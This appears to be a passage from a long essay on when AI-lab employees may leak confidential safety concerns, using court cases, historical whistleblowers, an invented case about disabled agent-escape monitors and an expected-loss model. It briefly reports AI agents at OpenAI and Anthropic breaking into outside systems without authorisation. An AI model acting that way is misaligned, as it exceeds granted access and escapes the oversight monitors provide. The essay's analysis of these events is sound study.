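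Each of these judgments binds only the country that lost the case. Google DeepMind's staff in London could still cite them, because Britain has signed the same treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, and British courts must take the judgments into account when a Convention right is at issue. Staff in California could not cite them, though a reviewer there can use their reasoning.

### American tests

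Shaidon Blake, a prisoner in Maryland, sued two guards over a beating without using the prison's standard complaint procedure. Federal law bars prisoners from suing over prison conditions until they have exhausted the "available" remedies. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ross v. Blake* (2016), the justices refused to excuse prisoners who reasonably misunderstand the rules, but held that a remedy is not available if any of these is true:

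- It is a "simple dead end", because officials are "unable or consistently unwilling to provide any relief".
- It is so opaque that "no ordinary prisoner can discern or navigate it".
- Officials keep people from using it through "machination, misrepresentation, or intimidation".

Where the rules have several reasonable readings, the justices added, a prisoner should "err on the side of exhaustion".

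Congress wrote that law to reduce the number of prisoners' lawsuits, and the justices stressed that courts could add exceptions to an exhaustion rule created by judges but not to one in a statute. The last-resort condition is a moral rule, so a reviewer has more freedom to forgive an honest mistake, such as an employee's belief that a report to a team leader would reach the safety committee. The list of broken remedies also applies to company channels, because hotlines can fail in the same ways as prison complaint offices.

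A remedy can also become unavailable because the person's position has changed. In *Romano v. Ulrich* (2022), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a prisoner's transfer out of the state prison system's custody had made its complaint procedure unavailable to him. Someone who has resigned from an AI company may similarly find that its reporting line is open only to current staff. They do not have to try that line, but they can still write to a director.

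American courts have been much stricter with protesters who claim they had to break the law. In December 1989 about thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest against American involvement in El Salvador. They splashed imitation blood on the walls and obstructed the office's work. Three of them argued necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater and imminent harm when no legal alternative exists.

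In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected the necessity defence for all indirect protests against congressional policy, in which people break a law that is not itself the object of their protest. The judges wrote that legal alternatives will "never be deemed exhausted when the harm can be mitigated ...", reasoning that a protester can always petition Congress again, however poor the odds.

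If this rule were applied literally to AI, nobody could meet the last-resort condition, because Congress could restrict almost any model. But most of the judges' reasons do not fit a company. They were protecting a policy that elected representatives had adopted, and they found no evidence that anyone had shut the protesters out of the democratic process. They also pointed out that splashing a tax office could not itself stop any killing in El Salvador.

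An employee who gives a regulator or reporter evidence of a concealed danger supplies information the recipient lacked, and this is more direct than a symbolic protest. The Ninth Circuit judges left open that a person engaged in direct disobedience might have no legal alternatives left, for example when blocking the delivery of a carcinogen that a city had ordered added to its drinking water. Still, federal courts in California follow the Ninth Circuit's rulings, so an employee facing federal charges there should not count on a necessity defence.

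Washington State's courts have taken a different view in state-law cases. Kenneth Ward broke into a pipeline facility and closed a valve to stop the flow of oil from Canada's tar sands. The trial judge kept evidence of necessity from the jury, which convicted him of burglary. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *State v. Ward*, an appeals court reversed the conviction in 2019 because excluding that evidence violated his right to present a defence. The Washington Court of Appeals' *State v. Ward* (2019) describes the state's test, which requires that "no reasonable legal alternative existed".

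The Washington Supreme Court explained what makes a legal alternative "reasonable" in *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (2021). The Reverend George Taylor had stood on railway tracks in Spokane to protest against coal and oil trains. He had already written to members of Congress, delivered petitions, lobbied the city council and worked on a local ballot initiative. A lower court held that there are always reasonable legal alternatives to breaking a law that is constitutional. The justices disagreed, giving the example of a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a snowstorm, and who could in theory have lobbied beforehand for an exception to the trespass law.

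The court held that "an alternative that has repeatedly failed when attempted is not a reasonable alternative". A defendant can put the question to a jury by offering evidence that they tried the alternative, had no time to try it, or had a history of futile attempts. The ruling decided only what a jury may hear, not whether Taylor was right, and it concerned crimes rather than breaches of contract. It also cites a limiting case, in which a man who armed himself after a shooting could not claim necessity because he had neither called the police nor shown that calling them would be futile.

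The American and European tests set very different thresholds. In *Schoon*, the possibility of success was enough to keep a channel open. Under *Ross*, a channel must offer some chance of relief, while Washington's courts ask whether it would be effective, and Article 15 excuses people from channels with a "low prospect". For AI staff, the right threshold depends on the effort and risk involved in trying. An anonymous report that takes an afternoon and puts nobody at risk is worth sending even with a one-in-twenty chance of success. If the same report would warn an executive who might then bring the release forward, those odds are too low to justify sending it.

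### What each defect excuses

Some defects in a channel excuse an employee from using it. Others only shorten the wait for an answer, or allow the employee to approach the next channel at the same time. Hardly any defect in a single channel justifies going straight to the press.

**Staff need not try a channel that does not cover them or their concern.** An Anthropic employee who thinks the Responsible Scaling Policy is too weak need not use the anonymous line, which takes only reports of violations, but should still raise the point in the general forum or with a director. If coverage is unclear, the advice in *Ross* to err on the side of trying is sensible, since the employee can send a short message asking whether the line accepts such concerns.

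A contractor's lack of legal protection makes reporting to California's attorney general riskier, but the report can still be useful.

**The channel lacks expertise.** An office that does not understand AI can still demand documents, question witnesses and hire someone who does. The employee therefore still has a duty to report to it, but may also approach a more expert channel without waiting for an answer. LawAI wrote in January 2026 that California's attorney general needed access to specialists to evaluate reports of catastrophic risk. An employee worried that a model could help people make nerve agents could send the attorney general a plain-language explanation and, on the same day, ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to check the technical claim.

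Silence from an office with no AI specialists is also little evidence of whether the employee is right. An employee who has heard nothing after a month still needs someone competent to check their reasoning for mistakes.

An employee need not try a channel that can neither act nor influence anyone who can. In the words of *Ross*, there is "nothing to exhaust". For example, if a danger has caused no incident and breaks no law, an employee can skip California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no clear power to make companies change anything.

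A congressional hearing or a technical check by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is worth seeking even though neither can stop a release, because a channel can have influence without formal power.

**A channel is captured when it answers to the people accused**, and an employee need not use it for a complaint about them. For example, if OpenAI's chief executive has approved a release against the safety team's advice, an employee may reasonably skip the Integrity Line, because the Compliance staff who run it ultimately report to him. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, does not report to the chief executive, and the committee can halt a release. The employee should write to Kolter before concluding that OpenAI has no working internal channel.

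An internal channel is captured when a person accused in a report can decide it, choose who decides it, or punish the people who do. The company's influence over the channel is not enough, because every internal channel depends on the company for its budget, and by that standard no employee would ever have to report internally. One accused director need not compromise the whole board, unless that director can remove the others, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta.

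**The channel exposes the reporter.** A serious risk of retaliation excuses an employee from using a channel in a way that identifies them. If the channel offers truly anonymous reporting, they should use it. If so few people have seen the evidence that even an anonymous report would identify the employee, they may go to the next channel instead.

That channel will usually be a public authority, such as California's attorney general. Fear of a manager does not excuse an employee from going to an authority, and Article 15 treats retaliation the same way. A newspaper is rarely safer, since a published test result would also narrow the list of suspects.

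When a channel is too slow, the employee need not wait as long for an answer but is rarely excused from sending the report. If a release is ten days away and the next quarterly summary to OpenAI's directors would come too late, the employee can write to the directors, give a deadline for an answer, and contact the attorney general the same day. If nobody replies, the employee has still tried the channel for as long as the danger allowed.

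How long an employee can reasonably wait for a channel to respond depends on whether the harm can be undone. A company can withdraw or repair a model that runs on its own servers, so an employee might reasonably wait past the release date for a regulator's answer if the danger grows slowly. But a company cannot recall copies of a model's weights once it publishes them, so a warning about that kind of release is useful only before publication.

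Several mild defects in one channel can together amount to a serious one. An office that lacks specialists and has no deadline for replying might not reach the question before the model is on sale. The employee should then judge the channel's overall chance of helping in time, not excuse each defect separately. It is also a mistake to add up defects from different channels. The attorney general may be neither captured nor slow, even if the company's hotline is captured and a congressional committee is slow.

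### Ellsberg, Drake and Snowden

People often cite three Americans who disclosed government secrets or waste when arguing about whether disclosure should be a last resort. The three used official channels to very different degrees.

Daniel Ellsberg worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon. In October 1969 he began copying a secret 7,000-page history of American decisions on Vietnam, later known as the Pentagon Papers. That November he gave part of it to Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and opposed the war. Fulbright asked the defence secretary to release the study, was refused, and did not publish his copy. Ellsberg also approached Senator George McGovern, another opponent of the war, who declined to release it. In March 1971 Ellsberg showed the study to a reporter from the New York Times, which began publishing it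 in June.

Senators Fulbright and McGovern could have acted, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in their official work. Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection when he read part of the study into a subcommittee's record that June, after the newspapers had started publishing. Fulbright and McGovern agreed with Ellsberg about the war, so they were not captured, but they were unwilling to use their power.

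The legislators' refusals are strong evidence that the channel was futile because they sympathized with Ellsberg. If a legislator who shares an employee's concern and has the power to act will not do so, a less sympathetic one is even less likely to. Ellsberg also tried the channel for about sixteen months and withheld the volumes on peace negotiations from the newspapers. Prosecutors charged him with crimes carrying up to 115 years in prison, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 over government misconduct, including a burglary at his psychiatrist's office. No court decided whether his disclosure was justified.

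Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), used the official channels far more fully. After the September 2001 attacks, he objected to the agency's warrantless surveillance and to an expensive data system called Trailblazer, which he thought was wasteful and worse for privacy than an alternative the agency had rejected. He told his superiors, the agency's inspector general and staff of the congressional intelligence committees. He also helped the Defense Department's inspector general investigate a complaint that three retired NSA employees and a former congressional aide had filed in 2002. The resulting report criticised the agency's handling of the programmes, but it was classified.

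Drake began talking to a Baltimore Sun reporter in about 2006. In 2007 the FBI searched his home and those of the four people who had signed the complaint. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, mostly over documents they said he had kept at home. They dropped all ten the next year, when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for misusing a government computer. The judge criticised how long the government had left him under investigation and gave him probation and community service.

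Drake had also spoken to the press by the time of the search, so his case does not prove that official reporting leads to prosecution. The searches of the other four are more troubling because the government never charged any of them. John Crane, a former official in the Defense Department inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had helped investigators identify the people behind the complaint. If he was right, the channel exposed the people who used it, which gave later whistleblowers a better reason to avoid it than its failure to act on the complaint.

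Edward Snowden has cited Drake's treatment as a reason for going to journalists in 2013. He says he raised concerns about surveillance with more than ten colleagues and supervisors, and that as a contractor he lacked the protection government employees had. The NSA says it found no evidence that he reported wrongdoing. In 2014 it released one email, from April 2013, in which he asked its lawyers whether presidential orders could override statutes. Records Vice News obtained in 2016 showed some other contacts with compliance staff, but no written complaint about mass surveillance. That year the House intelligence committee also rejected his account.

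Both sides may be telling the truth, since a spoken remark to a supervisor leaves no record. But asking about the legal status of presidential orders is not reporting wrongdoing, because it neither describes the danger nor gives evidence. Remarks to colleagues who could not change the programme do not count as a good-faith attempt either. Snowden's case for skipping the channels must therefore rest on the claim that using them would have been futile and dangerous.

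Snowden had a fairly strong case that official channels were dangerous to use, but a mixed case that they were futile. People who had used them had been searched. A secret court, which normally heard only the government's side, and the congressional intelligence committees had already approved or accepted the collection of Americans' phone records. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the collection had gone beyond what the statute allowed. But Snowden did not approach Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee who had warned publicly for years that the government was secretly stretching its surveillance powers. Wyden was bound by secrecy rules and might have done no more for Snowden than Fulbright did for Ellsberg, but Ellsberg had at least asked Fulbright and found out.

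| | Attempts through official channels | Strongest reason to treat the channels as closed |
|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg | Gave the study to senators over about sixteen months | Sympathetic senators with the power to publish declined |
| Drake | Superiors, two inspectors general, congressional staff | Critical report stayed secret, and the FBI searched the complainants' homes |
| Snowden | Disputed, and at most informal | The treatment of Drake and the others, and secret approval by overseers |

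AI staff have less excuse for skipping channels than Snowden did. Most of what they know is commercially confidential, not classified, so a legislator who receives it can discuss it with experts and hold a public hearing. Covered employees in California also have legal protection that Snowden lacked. A dated, written report naming the danger would have settled most of the dispute about Snowden's emails, whoever was right, so AI staff have reason to write one.

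### Telling capture from honest disagreement

An employee whose concern is rejected cannot show that a channel is captured merely by calling it biased. If that were enough, the last-resort condition would restrain nobody, because any employee who wanted to leak could report a concern, be refused and then call the channel corrupt. The Ninth Circuit raised this problem in *Schoon* when it discussed a man who had trespassed on an air force base to protest against a missile programme. He claimed that lobbying Congress was futile, but the judges said he was little different from many people whose "passionate beliefs are rejected by the will of the majority legitimately expressed".

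A refusal is weak evidence of capture because honest channels refuse many reports, but a refusal that ignores the main evidence is a much stronger sign. Suppose an honest safety office turns down 80% of the concerns it receives, and a captured one turns down all of them. An employee who initially saw a 10% chance of capture should raise that only to about 12% after a refusal. Now suppose an honest office fails to address the main evidence in 10% of its refusals, and a captured office in 60%. If the refusal ignores that evidence, the employee's estimate should rise to about 45%. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for any similar ones.

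A captured channel would reach the same answer whatever the evidence. The most useful signs are therefore those that show whether the evidence could have made a difference:

- **The reply.** An honest reply deals with the test result, for instance by pointing to a safeguard that the employee had overlooked. When two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring, the executives answered that the tests had to move fast, which would have been just as true if the danger had been ten times greater.
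- **The person who decided.** It is a bad sign if the decision came from someone whose own conduct was in question or whose bonus depended on the release date. An independent reviewer who reached the same conclusion is good evidence of disagreement.
- **The treatment of other reports.** A channel that sometimes upholds reports against senior people is unlikely to be captured, even if it rejected this one. A channel that has never upheld one may be captured, or may have received few good reports.
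- **The company's own rules.** If the framework requires a test and the reviewers waived it without explanation, the employee has more than a difference of opinion to complain about.
- **The treatment of the reporter.** Punishing someone for the report suggests that the company wanted to suppress it. A dismissal for another stated reason is ambiguous, as the 2026 dismissals at OpenAI were, until someone can test the reason.

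The Supreme Court had evidence of the first kind in *Ross*. Some Maryland wardens had a rubber stamp for rejecting prisoners' complaints whenever another unit was investigating the same matter, evidently without considering the merits. But in a few cases, prisoners who appealed to a higher office got a decision on the merits. An employee who gets a similarly automatic rejection from a company's hotline has good reason not to try it again, but should still try the board.

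An employee can more easily tell whether a channel is weak or captured by asking, when reporting a concern, what result would persuade the company to delay the release. An honest reviewer can usually name one, such as a filter that fails more than 1% of the time. If the filter then fails 5% of the time and the company releases anyway, the employee has strong evidence that it was never going to act on the test. If the filter fails 0.5% of the time, the company has rejected the concern fairly, even if the employee would have chosen a stricter limit.

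Companies hold most of the evidence about how they handled a report, so it would be unfair to make the employee prove capture beyond doubt. *Guja* and *Heinisch* suggest a reasonable way to divide the burden of proof. The employee has to give specific grounds that others can check, and the company then has to show that the channel worked, for example with the reviewer's notes or figures on how many concerns led to changes. If the company produces nothing, whoever assesses the dispute may give more weight to the employee's account. But the company may have a legitimate reason to keep a file private, such as another employee's confidentiality, so a failure to produce evidence should not decide the matter alone.

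If a channel rejects the concern out of honest disagreement, the employee may still take the same evidence to the next one, such as the attorney general. But that refusal should lower their confidence more than one from a captured channel, which is almost no evidence about whether the model is dangerous. A refusal by competent people who studied the evidence and had nothing to gain is a reason to think the employee may be wrong, and several such refusals are a stronger one. If a board committee, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a sympathetic legislator's technical adviser have each examined the test result and found the safeguards adequate, the employee has in one sense used up the channels, but has much weaker grounds for giving the result to a newspaper than when they started.

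## Judging a case step by step

An employee deciding whether to break a promise of secrecy can work through seven steps, and so can someone who reviews that decision later:

1. State the concern and the evidence for it.
2. List the channels open to this particular person.
3. Record what the person tried and what answer came back.
4. Set a waiting time from the urgency of the danger.
5. Get independent legal and technical advice.
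6. List the lawful steps that remain.
7. Judge whether any of them could still address the concern in time and with less harm.

It helps to write down each answer before going on to the next step. People who decide first and fill in the record afterwards tend to remember the evidence that supports their decision.

### An invented case

Dana, an invented safety researcher, works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer, testing AI agents before release. In February she notices that the software meant to flag agents trying to leave their test environment was switched off during 11 of 40 tests. The company promised in its published framework to monitor every such test. Dana tells her manager, then uses the company's reporting line. On 20 March the company closes her report as "reviewed, no further action" without giving reasons. It is due to start testing a more capable model in the same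 environment on 1 July.

Dana starts by writing her concern on one page. She separates what she saw (the logs of 11 tests) from what she infers (that an agent could have got out unnoticed) and from what she does not know (whether some other system was watching). She also writes that she would change her mind if she saw proof that another system covered those tests.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguishes risk-related concerns, which are arguments that a system is causing or could cause harm, from trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy the system, and from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. This distinction helps with the wording of Dana's report. She can explain the danger without describing how the agents work, so the report need not contain trade secrets in this sense. But the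 fact that the monitors were off is still confidential, and its uselessness to a competitor does not entitle her to publish it.

Her list of channels, with the record of what she has tried, looks like this:

| Channel | What Dana had done by 20 March | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Told him on 24 February; he replied that the monitoring team was short of staff | Little, because he does not run that team |
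| The company's reporting line | Reported on 2 March; closed on 20 March without reasons | Explain the decision or pass the report to the directors |
| The board's safety committee | Nothing | Stop the tests |
| California's attorney general | Nothing | Investigate a breach of the framework |
| The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing | Check whether the gap is dangerous |
| A congressional committee | Nothing | Question the company in public |

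Dana has tried two of the six channels, so she is far from meeting the last-resort condition. The closed report is also weaker evidence of a bad channel than it feels to her. The reviewers might have sent the same four words whether they had studied the logs and found a second monitoring system or had never opened the file. Dana should ask once, in writing, for their reasons. SB 53 requires the company to update her on its investigation but not to explain its conclusion, so it could lawfully refuse. A refusal would be stronger evidence of a bad channel than the first reply was.

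She should record whom she told, when, what she said and how they answered. She does not need to take copies of the logs home for this, and doing so could breach her contract.

Dana sets a waiting time by working backwards from 1 July. Installing the monitors would take about ten days, so she needs a decision by 20 June, three months after the line closed her report. The directors can read one page quickly, so she asks them to reply by 10 April. If they do not, she will write to the public authorities that week, which leaves the authorities ten weeks before 20 June. An employee without such a date has to estimate how much danger each month of waiting adds, which is harder and more open to exaggeration.

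Dana then needs legal and technical advice. The company's lawyers act for the company, so she pays for her own. Her lawyer confirms that section 1102.5 protects a report to the attorney general about the breached framework, and that no statute would protect her if she gave the logs to a reporter. She takes the technical question to an engineer who runs the test servers and already has access to the logs. He finds that a backup system recorded four of the 11 tests, so Dana corrects her page to say that seven ran without any monitoring.

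An expert outside the company would be more independent than the engineer, but Dana would need permission to show them the logs. The engineer's correction was still useful, because if Dana had told a newspaper about 11 unmonitored tests, the company could have disproved the number and used the error to dismiss Dana's other claims.

### Refusing, resigning and acting together

Dana also has lawful options outside official channels, such as refusing to run more tests until the monitors work. California's section 1102.5 also forbids employers to punish someone for refusing to take part in an activity that would break the law, so she has some protection as long as the tests breach the framework. If the framework did not mention monitoring, the company could probably dismiss her for refusing. Refusing can also make things worse. If Dana is the person who would notice a strange result, the next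 tests will go ahead with less oversight.

Union organisers at Google DeepMind in London want a right to refuse that would apply even when no law is broken. According to Steinhorn, they want it to cover technology that could let governments kill civilians indiscriminately or carry out surveillance. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that two unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that settles disputes between employers and unions. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, and the company would have to respect the result. Talks about voluntary recognition had already failed. A union official complained that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", and the company replied that it had acted in good faith throughout.

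A union agreement would bring lasting benefits to people with a continuing objection, but it is too slow for someone in Dana's position, since staff had still not voted by early December.

Resignation is quicker. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving because both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, so he gave them up. He kept his shares in OpenAI.

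Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, although the headline on that interview calls him a whistleblower. He feared that the pressure to race would lead the company to cut corners later. He could express that opinion about the direction of the industry without revealing a secret. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him while still working there, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

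Within days, three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backed the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, thought Amodei's essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon. House members of both parties then urged their leaders to act on what they called "warning shots", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). By the end of the month, Speaker Mike Johnson had still not promised any legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

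Few people who resign can expect that much attention. Coxon spoke up seven weeks after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when an insider's warning was easy to believe. Zoë Hitzig had left OpenAI in February and explained why in a guest essay for the New York Times. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reported her resignation as one of several that week, and Congress did not respond to it as it did to Coxon's.

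Resigning harms the cause as well as the person. Dana would lose access to the logs, so she would not know whether the company had fixed the monitors. She could also no longer refuse tasks, object in meetings or correct her own mistakes by asking a colleague.

### The open letters of 2024 and 2026

The thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 asked companies to create a verifiably anonymous process for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They wrote that staff should remain free to report to the public until this process existed.

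This is looser than the last-resort condition because it would let an employee go to the press when the company had not built the right process, even if a regulator was ready to take the report. In 2024 the difference was small, because hardly any authority was equipped to receive such a report. Now that California's attorney general takes reports from covered employees, a missing company process is a much weaker reason for going to the press.

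Some of what the signatories wanted has since happened, though it is unclear how much the letter contributed. OpenAI had already dropped its standard non-disparagement clause. SB 53 has since partly addressed another of their complaints, that whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts. Senator Grassley's bill would go further if it passed. Sayidali and colleagues describe it as the first serious attempt in Congress to protect AI whistleblowers.

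The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The signatories asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not ask for a slowdown, although NPR described the letter as a call for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they did not want a pause.

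The modest request helps explain who signed. The signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the text. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduced a rough count from the first day, in which signatories made up about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and include many people with no connection to model development. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the signatories had played down the danger. The blogger agreed in part but thought the letter needed vague wording to get so many signatures.

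In the following weeks, President Trump floated further controls on AI development, Semafor reported. In mid-August Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and days later OpenAI paused some of its model work, although neither company was stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had also paused some work after its own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, but had resumed most of it by 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the state legislators behind three frontier AI laws called on the companies to agree a common framework for pacing.

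Fortune (2026) linked the companies' pauses partly to the alarm among staff. The breach itself is at least as good an explanation, because OpenAI gave its new model's cybersecurity risks as the reason. The letter did clearly let more than a thousand people state a worry openly at little risk to their jobs. Staff who sign a letter their chief executive has also signed learn little about how the company would treat them if they disagreed with him.

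Staff have had less success when writing to oppose their employer's plans. In early 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter urging the companies to resist military pressure to loosen their limits on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Google signed its classified contract with the Pentagon that April.

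### Whether these steps must come first

The last-resort condition covers any lawful and less harmful means, so depending on the concern, an employee may need to try a public statement that reveals nothing confidential before leaking. Someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, for example, has no secret that would prove it. Coxon's posts and the July letter made that case as well as any leaked document could have, so a person with this worry who leaks instead of speaking publicly has skipped the obvious alternative.

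Dana's concern is different because it consists of one confidential fact. She could write that companies should monitor their agents better, but readers wouldn't learn that her own company had switched off its monitors, and telling them would break her promise. Google researchers face the same problem, and according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, they have asked for more freedom to discuss the dangers in public. For a narrow concern like Dana's, public authorities are the better lawful route because she can tell them the fact itself.

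Signing the July letter would therefore not count as trying to get the monitors fixed, though it would count as trying to address a concern about the pace of development.

Of Dana's options, refusing to run the unmonitored tests comes closest to being compulsory. If she kept running them while preparing to expose them, she would add to the danger she objected to. She should at least ask to be excused, unless her presence makes the tests safer.

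Employees should not have to resign before breaching confidence, because resigning harms both them and the cause. A reviewer might reasonably take a resignation as evidence of sincerity, as with Coxon's lost shares, but should not hold it against Dana that she stayed. Staff also should not have to strike or resign en masse first if that would do more harm than the breach.

### Acting now or trying a channel first

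Suppose Dana is considering giving the logs to a newspaper now instead of trying the remaining channels until 20 June. The simple calculation below uses invented numbers to show which facts the choice depends on.

- H is the harm she fears, set at 100. If nobody does anything, it eventually happens.
- q is the chance that disclosure prevents it, here 0.3.
- C is the cost of the disclosure itself, here 20. It includes the broken promise, the damage to colleagues and any help the logs give to criminals.
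- p is the chance that the remaining channels solve the problem.
- r is the chance that trying them blocks a later disclosure, for example because the company locks the logs, here 0.2.
- t is the wait in months, here 3.
- λ (lambda) is the monthly rate at which the harm might strike, here 0.02, or about 2% a month.

The chance of getting through the wait unharmed is S = e^(−λt), which is about 0.94. The two expected losses are:

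Loss from acting now = (1 − q)H + C

Loss from trying first = (1 − S)H + S(1 − p)[rH + (1 − r)(loss from acting now)]

If Dana discloses now, the harm still happens 70% of the time, and disclosing adds a loss of 20. Her expected loss is 70 + 20 = 90.

If she tries the channels first, there is a 5.8% chance that the harm strikes during the wait, which adds 5.8 to the expected loss. Otherwise, there is no loss if the channels work. If they fail, she has a 20% chance of being unable to disclose, with a loss of 100, and an 80% chance of being back where she started, with a loss of 90. That averages 92. With p, the chance that the channels work, at 0.1, failure adds 0.94 × 0.9 × 92, or about 78, for a total of 83.8. That is lower than the 90 she started with, so trying the channels first is better, even though they will probably fail.

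| Monthly harm rate | Chance that the channels work | Loss from acting now | Loss from trying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 90 | 83.8 |
| 0.02 | 3% | 90 | 89.9 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 90 | 92.5 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 90 | 93.0 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 90 | 89.3 |

At the slow rate, the two options break even when the channels have about a 3% chance of working. The figure is this low because disclosure cuts the expected loss only from 100 to 90 in this example, so even a small chance of a solution with no loss can match it.

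The result changes if the danger is imminent. At a rate of 0.3, there is a 59% chance that the harm occurs within three months, and trying the channels first loses 93. The channels would then need about an 18% chance of success to justify the wait. Dana could also shorten the wait by writing to several authorities on the same day, which lowers t in the formula.

The answer also changes if disclosure is more likely to work. If publishing the logs had an 80% chance of forcing the company to install the monitors, acting now would lose only 40, compared with 49.9 for trying the channels first, and the channels would need about a 30% chance of success to do as well. Most of that difference comes from the risk that the company shuts her out. An employee with a strong case for disclosure therefore has the most to lose from a channel that alerts the company, and should look hardest for one that doesn't,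 such as a confidential report to the attorney general.

The formula also assumes that Dana is right about the danger. If there is a 40% chance that she has misread the logs, the expected harm falls from 100 to 60. Disclosing now would then lose 42 + 20 = 62, slightly more than the 60 lost by doing nothing. So the engineer's half hour with the logs could matter more to her decision than anything she learns about newspapers.

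### Why duty-based views reject the sum

In the calculation, a broken promise is one harm among others, and a large enough benefit always outweighs it. Many philosophers, especially followers of Immanuel Kant, deny that morality works this way. In their view, a promise gives the other party a claim on the person who made it, and that person cannot cancel the claim whenever breaking the promise would do more good overall. If a criminal used the published logs to attack someone, the victim could object that Dana had exposed them to danger for the sake of others, and replying that the others were more numerous would not be much of an answer.

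The two approaches can also disagree about whether to try a channel that will probably fail. If the board's committee has only a 1% chance of acting, the sum favours skipping it. A duty-based thinker may reply that the directors are entitled to hear the complaint before Dana breaks a promise to their company, however unlikely they are to agree. Duties can also require more than the sum does. If running the unmonitored tests is wrong, Dana must refuse even if a colleague will take over within the hour and her refusal prevents nothing.

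Followers of either approach still need to know how urgent the danger is. Most duty-based thinkers accept that an emergency can release a person from a promise, and a 59% chance of catastrophe within three months is an emergency, while a 6% chance may not be. The safest way to use the numbers is to identify the belief the decision depends on and check it, without treating a difference of a few percentage points as permission to act.

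### Common errors

Exaggerating the urgency is the easiest mistake, and it can justify almost anything. If the channels have a 10% chance of success, Dana's decision switches to acting now once the monthly rate of harm passes about 0.18. To act now on that ground, she would have to believe that the harm has at least a 42% chance of happening within three months, and few test results could support that belief. A reviewer can ask whether she wrote down her estimate before deciding, and whether the engineer who saw the same logs would give a similar one.

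People also call channels futile without having tried them. In the example, the answer depends on whether the chance of success is zero or slightly more than 3%, and nobody can tell which from a general impression that boards never listen. Dana would need specific evidence, such as a committee that has not met for a year. Without it, writing a one-page letter takes less effort than arguing about whether it would work.

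Some employees make the opposite mistake and keep sending the same report. If Dana sends the same page to the reporting line every three months for a year, there is a 21% chance that the harm has happened by then, even at the slow rate. Reporting to the same office again makes sense if she has new evidence or can correct a misunderstanding. Otherwise she should go to someone new or accept the answer.

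The last error is hard for any one employee to notice, because it arises when many people judge alone. Suppose ten employees have all seen the logs, the monitoring gap is in fact harmless, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to leak. The chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Nobody can take a leak back, so the least cautious person in the group decides for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

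The remedy is to compare conclusions before acting. If members of the group leak only when at least one other member has independently reached the same view, the chance of a wrongful leak falls to about 9%. The true improvement would be smaller, because people who read the same misleading log tend to make the same mistake. Rawls made a related proposal that minorities with similar grievances coordinate their disobedience, though his aim was to limit the total amount of disobedience. AI staff should compare conclusions only with colleagues who already have access to the evidence.

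The same arithmetic is no reason for ten people to hold back from reporting to the attorney general. Officials can look into a mistaken report and close it, so an extra one does little damage. The danger is that each of the ten assumes someone else has already reported the concern.

### When the condition is met

Suppose the company never explains its decision, the board's committee does not reply by 10 April, and neither the attorney general nor the federal recipients have acted by 20 June. The engineer has confirmed that seven tests ran unmonitored, and the new model is still due on 1 July. Dana has then met the last-resort condition for this concern.

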